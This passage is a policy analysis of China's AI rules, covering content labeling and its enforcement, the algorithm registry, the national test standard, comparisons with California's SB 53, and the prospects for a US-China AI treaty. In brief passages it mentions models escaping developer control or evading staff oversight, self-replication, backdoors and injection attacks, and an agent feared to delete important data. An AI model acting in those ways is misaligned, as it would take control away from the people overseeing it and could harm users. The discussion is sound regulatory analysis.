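The rules also leave a gap for foreign tools. The 2024 draft exempted companies and institutions that did not offer their services to the public in China, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. The final measures have a similar limit because they apply only to services covered by the earlier rules. A video generator that serves only customers abroad does not have to add the AIGC metadata field, so its videos reach Chinese platforms looking the same as files whose metadata has been removed.

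Private use is the hardest case. Lin could make the clip on a home computer with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. No service provider would be involved, so no company would have to add a label. Lin would still have to declare the clip when posting it, but someone trying to deceive people would not do so. For this reason, the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet policy, rated visible labels and audible warnings poorly in 2024. It added that they may do nothing about harm that has already happened.

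Chinese legal scholars have also criticized the drafting of the labeling measures. The article *Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations* finds that the measures assign overlapping duties, set uneven standards for fulfilling them and lack rules on remedies. For example, if a platform wrongly labeled a journalist's real footage as suspected AI content, the measures would give the journalist no procedure for correcting the label.

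### Enforcement since September 2025

The CAC began enforcing the rules within three months. On 25 November 2025 it announced action against a group of apps, and Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a law-firm newsletter, lists their violations. Some tools put no label on their output or on exported files, and some left out the metadata or put it in the wrong place. Some platforms failed to check for the hidden label or gave users no way to declare AI content. The CAC summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the faults, and imposed penalties that included removal from app stores.

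In April 2026 the CAC named the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for similar failures. It ordered steps including formal warnings and stricter accountability for the staff responsible, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). The labeling measures also require app stores to ask whether an app offers generative AI and to check its labeling materials. The CAC reported in July that Huawei's store had added a special review of filings and labels.

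The totals for individual accounts are much larger, but few of them measure labeling alone. The clearest total comes from a campaign against unlabeled AI content, whose results the CAC announced on 12 February 2026. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) lists 13,421 penalized accounts and more than 543,000 removed items. Later totals, including those in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) and a CAC notice of 6 November, cover other offenses.

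| Announced in 2026 | What the count covers | Accounts | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Unlabeled AI content | 13,421 | 543,000 |
| 6 July | First phase of a national campaign: unfiled models, weak safeguards, poisoned training data, missing labels and other faults | 26,000 | 6 million |
| 2 September | Second phase: false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and other abuses | 49,000 | 5.61 million |
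| 6 November | AI impersonation of public figures | 3,961 | 47,000 |

Many of the accounts in the second phase would probably have been penalized even if they had labeled their content correctly. The CAC's full statement on that phase gives examples including disturbing cartoons aimed at children, invented disaster scenes, and AI parodies that rewrote the characters of *Journey to the West* and other classic novels. The November notice describes accounts that cloned celebrities' voices to sell goods or spread a false story that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. Police also pursue the people behind such stories. *Police Publish Ten Cases of Online Rumors Made with AI Tools* (Liang and Hao, 2026) reports on a batch of cases that the Ministry of Public Security released in late November.

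The headline figure in OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an incident database entry, is misleading. The headline attributes all the removals to missing AI labels, but the entry itself refers to "AI-generated videos and other content". Lexology's *China makes AI labelling a compliance priority for online platforms* (2026) reports that regulators had by then widened enforcement to the labeling of short videos in general.

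How many companies and users comply is harder to establish. Yu wrote that the main platforms had largely complied after four months. By Yu's preliminary count, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Ernie Bot and other major services had labeled more than 150 billion items and supplied over a billion files with embedded labels. Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and other large platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items. These counts show that the companies built the system and run it at scale, but they do not give a compliance rate because Yu does not estimate how much AI content went out unlabeled. Yu's favorable assessment also predates the penalties of April 2026.

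Yu also cites a survey of internet users one month after the rules took effect. In it, 76.4 percent said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60 percent found them effective as a warning. The secretariat of TC260, which had issued guidance on how to apply the labels, ran the survey, which did not test whether the labels helped people tell real content from generated content.

### Labels as a subject for agreement

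A shared technical standard for provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from, looks achievable. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act also requires generative AI providers to mark their output in ways that both people and machines can read. According to *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), the act requires these marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but the technical standards defining those terms were still being developed in March 2026. China already has a working format, which took legal force six months after it was published. In *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements*, the IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news media, points to parallel moves in Spain.

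Governments could agree that platforms everywhere would read one another's metadata fields, recognize a common list of producer codes and require digital signatures. This would close the gap left by foreign tools if the companies behind them follow the rules, but it would not cover private use of open-weight models. Compliance would also be unusually easy to check. A European regulator could open an account with Heron's video generator, make a clip and inspect the file, without visiting a laboratory or seeing trade secrets.

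Yu lists mutual recognition of hidden labels between platforms among the CAC's next tasks. Yu also hopes for an international consensus, but speaks of sharing China's experience and does not propose a treaty. The link to real-name accounts could be an obstacle, since some governments would not want the police to be able to trace a video to its maker through a number in the file. Those governments could adopt the AI mark without the identity checks.

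Even a perfect provenance standard would not show how dangerous a model is. The AIGC field identifies a company and an item, but has no entry for the model, its version or the results of any safety test. Output from a simple image generator and from the most capable model in the world is labeled with the same value, 1. A provider whose chatbot produced workable instructions for shutting down a power grid would fully meet the labeling requirement if the text had a superscript "AI" at the top.

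## The view that the rules prepare China to commit

Regulators could introduce labels quickly because companies already had to file their services. People who think domestic rules prepare China for a treaty expect the same approach to work for severe risks. They reason that Chinese regulators have had years of practice, that the state already knows who runs each public AI service, and that companies are used to asking permission before they release one. Regulators also reuse the tools of each rule in the next, and a central regulator can order companies to comply with any agreement the state has signed.

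Most of the evidence for this view on practice and reuse comes from Sheehan, while Zhang and colleagues explain how regulators could extend the existing tools to catastrophic risks. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites Sheehan and concludes that "China might be ready for these discussions", meaning talks on shared safety practices rather than a treaty. Sheehan himself doubts that a binding agreement is possible for now.

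### Practice, records and habits

The regulators started with little expertise. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, recounts early meetings at which CAC officials reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", so company representatives fell back on metaphors. He thinks these meetings were awkward but probably necessary, because officials learned what they did not know and whom they needed to hire. In an April 2026 podcast interview, Differentiated Understanding's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, he described a much more capable system. He estimated that China had passed eight or nine AI regulations and said that CAC staff had gained practice from three or four years of receiving companies' documents.

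Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China also has "extensive experience with the nuts-and-bolts processes of regulating AI" and gained it without dramatically slowing innovation. The effect on innovation matters because a government that expected mandatory testing to cripple its industry would have a strong reason to refuse a treaty requiring it.

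The registry gives officials detailed records. Sheehan found from screenshots in the CAC's user manual that companies must list the open-source and in-house datasets they used to train an algorithm and state whether it uses biometric or identity data. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. If China signed an agreement on frontier AI, its officials would at least know which companies to contact first, although a laboratory that offers nothing to the public does not have to file.

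The registry began as simple record-keeping. In 2023, although no new provision on registration required it, officials started to withhold acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe enough. Chinese developers therefore already expect to delay a launch until the state agrees.

Chinese companies have been less reliable about promises that no regulator enforces. Three of them, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, were among the twenty companies that pledged in Seoul in 2024 to publish frontier safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so. Chinese companies are used to obeying their regulator, so an international commitment would probably change their behavior only once the government made it a domestic duty.

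### How one rule led to the next

Sheehan traces the drafting to 2019, when the CAC asked the AI Industry Alliance, a body set up at the request of several ministries, to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance formed a committee that held workshops with companies and academics, drafted technical requirements and collected examples of deepfake software. Late that year the CAC issued two rather crude rules on online video and online content. These included early versions of the duties to label synthetic media and promote approved material, which the rules of 2021 and 2022 set out more fully.

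Before the algorithm registry, China already required noncommercial websites to register, and the CAC had opened a registry for blockchains in 2019. The earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found came from the legal scholar Liu Deliang in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment advertised on Baidu's search engine. During the drafting, one expert pointed the CAC to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Sheehan calls the registry "regulatory scaffolding" because ministries writing new rules can refer companies to an existing form and procedure. Regulators have since applied their tools to labels, companion chatbots and AI agents.

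Some of the same people have also moved on to new subjects. In September 2023 the alliance created a committee on AI safety and security under Shi Lin, who had led the earlier work on deepfakes. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through the alliance. If the CAC wanted to draft rules on frontier safety, it could again turn to a body that knows the technology and the companies.

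China's narrow AI rules are weak evidence, however, that a treaty will follow, because they have not yet led even to a comprehensive domestic law. In 2023 Sheehan expected them to lead to one, much as narrow internet rules had led to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, and thought a draft might appear that year or the next.

### The power to give orders

The case of Toutiao, the news app whose algorithm prompted the first rules, best illustrates the regulators' power over companies. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently banned a joke-sharing app from the same company, ByteDance. ByteDance's founder, who had earlier said Toutiao should not push any values on its users, apologized publicly and promised to align its algorithms with national values.

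A government that can do this to one of its most successful technology companies could presumably make a developer carry out a safety test. But the crackdown came almost four years before the first AI rules took effect, so the regulators' power over companies did not come from those rules. The rules have given officials better information about what to order and a regular procedure for ordering it, but they have not removed the legal limits on what the CAC can demand.

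### Emergency preparedness

Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities in China, the United States and Britain, make the most developed proposal for extending the system. They describe the Interim Measures as a foundation for emergency preparedness because the Measures already put frontier developers under government oversight and require an assessment before release. They acknowledge that the current rules mainly address content and security rather than catastrophes.

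Zhang and colleagues start from China's Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of any disaster into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents among the dangers to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues argue that the first two phases still lack technical content. They propose to supply it through frontier safety policies, in which a developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them.

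They would make two additions to the existing approval process:

- **A new document.** The company would file a frontier safety policy with its other paperwork. The policy would name several capability thresholds above the current model's level and the safeguards that would apply at each.
- **New tests.** The security assessment would include tests for catastrophic risks in addition to the 31 risks in the current standard. Companies might, for example, have to run the tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed and report the results.

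Heron, the invented company, would then have to show that its chatbot discusses history acceptably and also test whether the model could help a novice culture a pathogen. Its policy might commit it to withhold the model if so. Regulators could let Heron choose its own thresholds, or set thresholds and safeguards for every developer.

This is a modest change to the procedure and has some precedent. Under a February 2024 version of the test standard, developers were supposed to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Officials also reacted quickly to a less serious problem in early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies, and the national cyber emergency team warned that it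 might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails and other important data.

The difficulty lies in the tests. Zhang and colleagues accept that safety policies work best against dangers that developers can foresee and measure, and that companies may underreport when they audit themselves. If the government does the testing instead, its requirements may be rigid. The policies could cover earlier stages of development, but approval comes only at public release, so regulators would need a way to enforce them before a company applied.

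Zhang and colleagues write about domestic preparedness and do not claim it would lead China to sign a treaty. Their proposal would still help implement a treaty, because California, New York and the European Union already use similar policies. Governments would find it easier to agree on common thresholds if their developers were already writing thresholds down.

### The comparison with the United States

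The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. According to ChinaFile, a 2026 executive order provided for 30 days of voluntary government oversight before a model's release. The binding duties come from three states, and only California's were in force in early December 2026.

| State law | In force | Main duties of large developers | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
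| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Publish a similar framework and pay for an independent audit every year | Required |

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. Most of the law's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, summarizes the risks the law covers as mass casualties or property damage to which a model materially contributes by helping with weapons, carrying out attacks autonomously or escaping its developer's control.

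Lawyers disagree about how far three state laws can substitute for a national one. Crowell & Moring calls them "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine reasons in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that developers will operate the same models in these states and nationwide. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Dougherty (2026) reports in Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market.

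The comparison supports only part of the case for China's readiness. China has a national regulator and a working system for approving AI before release, while the American federal government, which alone could sign a treaty, would have to build most of this. But American state laws deal directly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the likely subjects of a treaty on frontier AI. California, for example, requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, though they can launch without approval. China's approval process for chatbots does not require developers to prove that their products are safe in these respects.

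### How centralized the system is

The argument depends on a central authority that can turn international promises into domestic orders. Yet Sheehan describes a drafting process with many participants. A CAC bureau writes a text and circulates it to the agency's other bureaus, then to other ministries. The public comments on a draft, and the ministries review it again before it becomes final. More than a hundred experts may advise on a single regulation, and some write parts of it.

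These participants affect what the rules say. The market regulator co-signed the recommendation rules, and a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition appeared in the final text, probably at its request. The milder term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent's research institute, but its broad definition may have led regulators to cover more of the industry than they had planned. Officials compete over enforcement too. In 2018 the CAC and the broadcasting regulator separately summoned the same companies within a month.

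The agency in charge has also changed. In the Differentiated Understanding interview, Sheehan divides recent history into three periods. The science and industry ministries led from 2017 to 2020, and the CAC led from about 2021 to 2023. The leadership then wanted to put more weight on economic growth, so it gave the job of coordinating AI policy to the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency. Sheehan had already questioned whether the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content to subjects such as frontier research. The officials with the most practice might therefore not be the ones who carry out a treaty.

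All this suggests that the system can take on new aims, although Beijing probably couldn't order a complete set of frontier rules and have it the next day. The CAC's original concerns had nothing to do with delivery workers, but its rules came to cover their schedules, and the delivery companies adjusted their software. Meituan stated in its registry entry that it calculates four delivery times and gives the driver the longest. Sheehan adds that anecdotal evidence suggests the work is still grueling, so adding a new aim to the rules can change a company's algorithm without achieving much.

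The delivery workers also had millions of sympathizers online, and the market regulator was pursuing its own campaign against monopolies. Frontier safety has support among Chinese scientists and scholars, but a danger that has not yet hurt anyone is unlikely to cause the same outcry. Companies that helped soften the rules on chatbots would have at least as much reason to resist limits on their most advanced models. China could probably add frontier safety to its rules if the leadership made it a priority, but much less easily otherwise.

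### Capacity and willingness

This argument concerns only a state's capacity to make companies do what a treaty requires, not its willingness to accept the obligation. A state can have either without the other; a country with an excellent tax office, for example, may still refuse to sign a tax treaty.

Sheehan praises China's regulatory experience, but in the same essay he writes that binding agreements between China and the United States are "probably not possible right now". He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange warnings and testing methods. Under this approach, binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary.

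China's reasons for building its capacity also reveal little about its willingness to commit. Sheehan found that Chinese policymakers regard global leadership in AI regulation as a "nice-to-have" rather than a significant motive. They began by regulating recommendation algorithms, which hardly featured in the international debate.

China's willingness to accept limits on AI can also change faster than its capacity to enforce them. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership saw the country's technological and economic position. The registry, which opened in 2022, continued to expand after the leadership shifted back to economic growth in 2023. A leadership that felt behind might refuse limits that its regulators could enforce. A syndicated column in Jewish World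 Review identifies the main challenge as persuading Chinese officials that AI safety is not a way to hold China back.

Recent diplomacy has been friendlier in tone. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported on an agreement in September 2026. In November, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither the channel nor Xi's call for cooperation binds China to anything.

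Capacity may still affect willingness by making a commitment easier to meet. If Chinese developers already had to test for dangerous capabilities, a treaty that required such tests would mean little extra work for them. Capacity could also reduce willingness, since a government that can restrain its own developers has less need of an agreement that lets foreigners check on them. But Beijing cannot use domestic rules to restrain developers in the United States, so it has a reason to want a treaty however good or bad its own registry is.

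## The view that the rules control content, not frontier risk

People who hold this view accept that China has an experienced regulator and a working approval process, but argue that officials built both to control what the public reads and watches. The four sets of rules barely address the dangers that a treaty on frontier AI would cover, so the regulators' experience may count for less.

People often conflate the claim that officials did not write China's AI rules for frontier safety with the claim that the rules cannot be adapted for it. The first could be true even if the second is false. Customs services, for example, began by collecting duties and now also search for explosives, though they first needed scanners and new training. The wording of the Chinese rules is strong evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second.

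### Who has to file

The duty to file depends on a service's influence on the public, not on the model's capability or the computing power used to train it. A small company's horoscope chatbot must therefore be filed, but the most capable model in China would not have to be if its developer kept it for internal use.

This trigger comes from the control of news and social media. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang traces it to 2017, when the CAC began to require security assessments of new technologies in online news. A 2018 rule, the source of the present wording, extended the requirement to other internet services. Zhang counts more than 30 sets of rules on online content since 2011. The CAC's predecessor belonged to the Party's propaganda department, which helps explain why the agency treated chatbots much like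 a new kind of publisher.

The exemptions for research and internal use matter as much as the trigger, because thieves could steal a model's trained parameters before its public release. In January 2024 Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, counted 238 large language models in China, of which only about 40 had regulatory approval. Many of the others may have been harmless research projects or products for businesses, but much AI development was outside the approval process.

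### What the tests look for

The national test standard, GB/T 45654-2025, also mainly targets services that can shape opinion or mobilize people, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The Chinese word *anquan* in the title can mean either "safety" or "security". The translation mostly uses "safety", and a note explains that the standard mainly covers accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. Much of frontier safety, however, concerns deliberate abuse, such as a terrorist asking a model for help with a pathogen.

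The cybersecurity provisions mostly protect the AI system from attackers. Companies must monitor what users type to prevent data theft and injection attacks, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. They must also check for backdoors and fix flaws in their code. No clause requires them to assess how well the model could break into other people's systems.

The rules on training data leave a similar gap. A company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", mainly content that is politically forbidden, discriminatory, commercially unlawful or harmful to other people's rights. A collection of virology papers or published hacking tools would probably pass.

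Suppose Heron's new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. In the security assessment, it gives acceptable answers about Chinese history, avoids insults and refuses to promote terrorism, so it passes. A user then asks it for a program to break into a hospital's network, one harmless-looking step at a time, and each answer is ordinary code. A strict tester might fail such answers under a broad heading like "endangering national security", but the standard does not require Heron to include any questions about hacking. James Zhang and colleagues report that in 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, rated two of fifteen Chinese code-writing models as high risk. One of the academy's concerns was how often amateurs could obtain complete attack code.

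The standard's drafting history is even better evidence of its purpose. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* found in 2025 that the February 2024 version's passage on long-term risks was missing from both the draft national standard and the final one. The drafters therefore had wording on severe risks available and left it out. They may have thought it premature, or too vague for a standard full of percentages.

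Defenders of the rules can reply that the same filters could block dangerous instructions, and the standard partly supports them. It requires companies to refuse obviously extreme questions, screen what users type, suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden material and employ staff to monitor the service. These are real safeguards for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, and Heron could add weapons terms to its keyword list in an afternoon.

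Filters work less well when the request looks innocent. A security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same code, and the standard requires the model to answer every question unless it is obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content. Filters also do little about a model that acts on its own, and people who run an open-weight model at home can leave them out. The standard requires keyword checks for models that run on phones and other devices, but the newsletter says it is unclear how anyone could enforce this for open models.

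Content testing has also trained people who could learn to run other tests. Companies write banks of questions, update them every month and repeat their assessments after important changes to a model. The standard's main drafters also include a Hong Geng, apparently the Fudan University researcher who co-wrote James Zhang's proposal for catastrophic-risk tests. That proposal treats the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" standards. This overstates the case, because the thresholds measure how often a model's answers are acceptable rather than what the model can do.

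A reviewer can decide in seconds whether an answer insults an ethnic group. To find out whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, testers need biologists and perhaps a trial that compares people with and without the model. Testing for severe risks would follow the same pre-release routine but require mostly different expertise.

### Lenient rules as a signal to industry

Angela Zhang adds that, outside information control, the rules are not strict. She argues that the Interim Measures offer the public little protection, and that their main effect is to show investors, officials and courts that the leadership wants AI to grow. Her theory comes from the American legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argued that laws influence people by conveying information and helping them coordinate, as well as by punishing them. She expects these effects to be especially strong in China, where agencies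 and courts look to the leadership's current policy when a law is vague.

She offers four main kinds of evidence:

- **The final text.** Besides the changes already described, the CAC dropped a ban on profiling users. It also allowed companies to answer misuse with a warning, where the draft had required them to suspend or end the service.
- **The agencies involved.** The CAC wrote the draft alone, but six other bodies co-signed the final version, including the economic planning, science and industry ministries, which promote AI. The final text also cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis.
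- **Approvals.** Eleven companies received permission to launch about two weeks after the Measures took effect. Lawyers told her that, from late 2023, many companies only had to register with their local CAC office.
- **Liability.** By early 2024 nobody had used the AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company responsible for an infringement. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in an image made with the generator Stable Diffusion, and the presiding judge said that such protection would encourage people to use AI creatively.

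She attributes this leniency to the state of the economy and the government's own interests. A crackdown between 2020 and 2022 had cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than a trillion dollars, and youth unemployment passed 20 percent in June 2023. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has less reason to regulate them strictly.

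The softening of the draft is her best evidence, and the law firm Han Kun read the changes much the same way at the time. Other parts of her argument are weaker. She takes Article 17 to exempt many public services from the licensing requirement, whereas Pi and colleagues found that the requirement covers practically all of them. The easier local procedure may just be for apps built on a model that officials have already reviewed. She also concedes that rules labeled "interim" commit the government to little in the long run.

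Since she wrote, the CAC has begun enforcing its AI rules in large campaigns, mostly over content and labels, so the claim that companies face no enforcement is out of date. The test standard also took effect as a national standard in November 2025, though CSET considers it unclear how far officials can enforce its stricter provisions, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

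Other changes fit Angela Zhang's argument better. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 had included a draft AI Law, but the 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work for AI's "healthy development". A companion standard on data tagging requires companies to devote 3 percent of examples to making answers safer, down from 30 percent in the draft, though it added a minimum of 200 examples for each risk. Chinese regulation has therefore become stricter about content since 2024, but the leniency she described largely persists for other risks, including those a frontier treaty would cover.

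She expects the government to act forcefully once a danger is clear, but fears that by then it may be too late. She sees value in agreements with China because she thinks international rules can partly substitute for missing domestic ones. This reverses the argument that domestic rules prepare China for international commitments, since the weakness of those rules becomes a reason to seek an agreement. China would still need an agency able to enforce that agreement at home.

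### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 is a useful comparison because legislators wrote it for frontier safety. It was the first American state law specifically on that subject, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must have done one of the following:

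- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A large developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law requires it to follow the framework it publishes. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the state attorney general enforces the penalties, which can reach a million dollars.

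The four Chinese rules have no equivalent for most of these duties.

| Duty under SB 53 | Closest duty in the four Chinese rules |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | None |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test models against them | A security assessment, mostly of content |
| Publish a summary of the risk assessment with each new model | A self-assessment that goes to the CAC and stays confidential |
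| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | None; internal use is exempt |
| Explain how the company protects unreleased models from theft | None specific to models |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reports of illegal content and of users who break the law |
| Protect employees who report dangers | None; users and the public can complain |

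The difference is clearest in the duties on internal use. If Heron were a large developer in California, it would have to assess whether a model that only its staff used might evade their oversight. The Interim Measures would not cover the same model in Beijing.

SB 53 is a modest law in other respects. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that a model does not have to meet any substantive safety standard before release. According to the law firm Steptoe, earlier California proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, but the final law left these out.

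California may soon require more than SB 53 does. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations are not yet law, but if legislators adopt them, a Chinese law that only matched SB 53 would be weaker than California's rules.

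Western governments also began with narrower harms. Before SB 53, California had already passed laws on subjects such as digital replicas of dead people. SB 53 was a new statute rather than an extension of the replica law, with its own trigger, its own definition of harm and a reporting role for the state's emergency services office. California's example suggests that China could also move from content rules to frontier safety, though it might need new legislation to do so.

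### Whether a domestic law would make China more credible

China's leaders often call for international cooperation on AI safety. One argument for a Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53 is that it would lead foreign governments to take these appeals more seriously. American officials have little reason to trust speeches about safety while leading Chinese developers publish less about the dangers of their models than American companies do. Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations, according to James Zhang and colleagues. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it did not release the results.

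A binding law would be a bigger commitment from Beijing than a speech because it would restrict China's own companies. Angela Zhang argues that a law is also a more credible signal than a policy statement because rival agencies have to agree on it first. During the trade dispute of 2018 to 2020, the United States pressed China to change its national laws on technology transfer and intellectual property. A national law would be harder for the government to reverse because many agencies and courts apply it. By the same reasoning, a statute from the legislature would carry more weight abroad than another set of interim measures from the CAC.

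The gain in credibility would depend on publication. If regulators only added tests for severe risks to the existing confidential filing, Chinese models might become safer, but foreign governments would learn little. The threshold would also matter, because a Chinese law that copied California's figures for computing power and revenue might miss some capable developers with smaller budgets.

A Chinese law on frontier risk is not necessary for talks, since China and the United States opened a dialogue in May 2026 without one. It would probably matter more for a binding agreement, where each side must believe that the other will restrain its companies. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should go first when the US Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Even a strong law would not show that Beijing would let foreigners check whether Chinese companies complied.

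## The view that political interest decides, not domestic law

Some observers expect Chinese leaders to sign agreements that help them against the United States, raise China's standing or come from a partner they trust. These observers expect the leaders to refuse any other agreement, no matter how good the CAC becomes at testing chatbots.

The view has an American version and a Chinese one. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks Chinese leaders do not want serious limits. Chinese officials and scholars reply that China does want rules, but not rules written in Washington. Neither version relies much on domestic law, and McGuire's essay on the subject does not mention the algorithm registry or the Interim Measures.

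### McGuire's argument

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, describes China's willingness to make and keep "robust international commitments on AI safety" as low. McGuire accepts that the two countries share some dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to build a biological weapon, but he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States. He estimated that Chinese developers were about eight months behind at the time and could hope to catch up, and he expects China to reject any limit that would stop them from doing so.

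Part of McGuire's evidence comes from the talks in Geneva in May 2024, the only AI dialogue the Biden administration held with China. He writes that the American technical experts explained which shared risks worried them most, while the Chinese diplomats complained about controls on chip exports. The rest comes from arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists have called a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They have also argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire expects Chinese leaders to see limits on AI the same way. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which Washington and Moscow agreed within nine months on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

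He sees three ways to change China's position. The United States could loosen its chip controls and hope for good faith, wait for an AI disaster to frighten both sides, or apply "maximum pressure", which he prefers. He believes the American lead could grow to eighteen or twenty-four months if Washington closed the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips, and that Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it. In the meantime, he would allow a dialogue only if it dealt with safety alone.

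President Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has made a similar argument. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent saw the American lead in AI as the reason Beijing was interested in guardrails at all.

McGuire's account of China's motives is more convincing than his remedy. If Chinese leaders refuse limits because they fear falling behind, a wider gap could make them more determined to refuse. He assumes the effect reverses once the gap is large enough, but no one has tested this. He also thinks no agreement can be verified at present, yet expects a weaker China to comply because better American models would help detect cheating. He does not explain how a better model would find a training run hidden in a Chinese data center.

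### Ready, but not on American terms

Singapore's Straits Times published the other version of this view in October. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) writes that Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards. Lim begins with China's response to a September essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic. Amodei called for frontier development to be paced and warned of grave risks, but also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" as obstacles to global AI governance.

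In the statement, Guo attacked the framing but did not say whether China would object to a slower pace. Chinese officials had reason to be suspicious, because a proposal to slow down that treats China as the opponent could look like a plan to keep it in second place, and McGuire openly recommends increasing the American lead.

Chinese scholars have been more specific about what they would accept. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) collects views published around the Beijing summit, which do not represent government policy but help to shape the debate. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets three conditions:

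- **Reciprocity.** Both countries would exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models. China would not accept being "folded passively" into a framework that the United States defined alone.
- **Limited scope.** Talks would cover high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and would not become an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers.
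- **Openness.** Developing countries would take part, so that AI governance did not become a club of a few technological powers.

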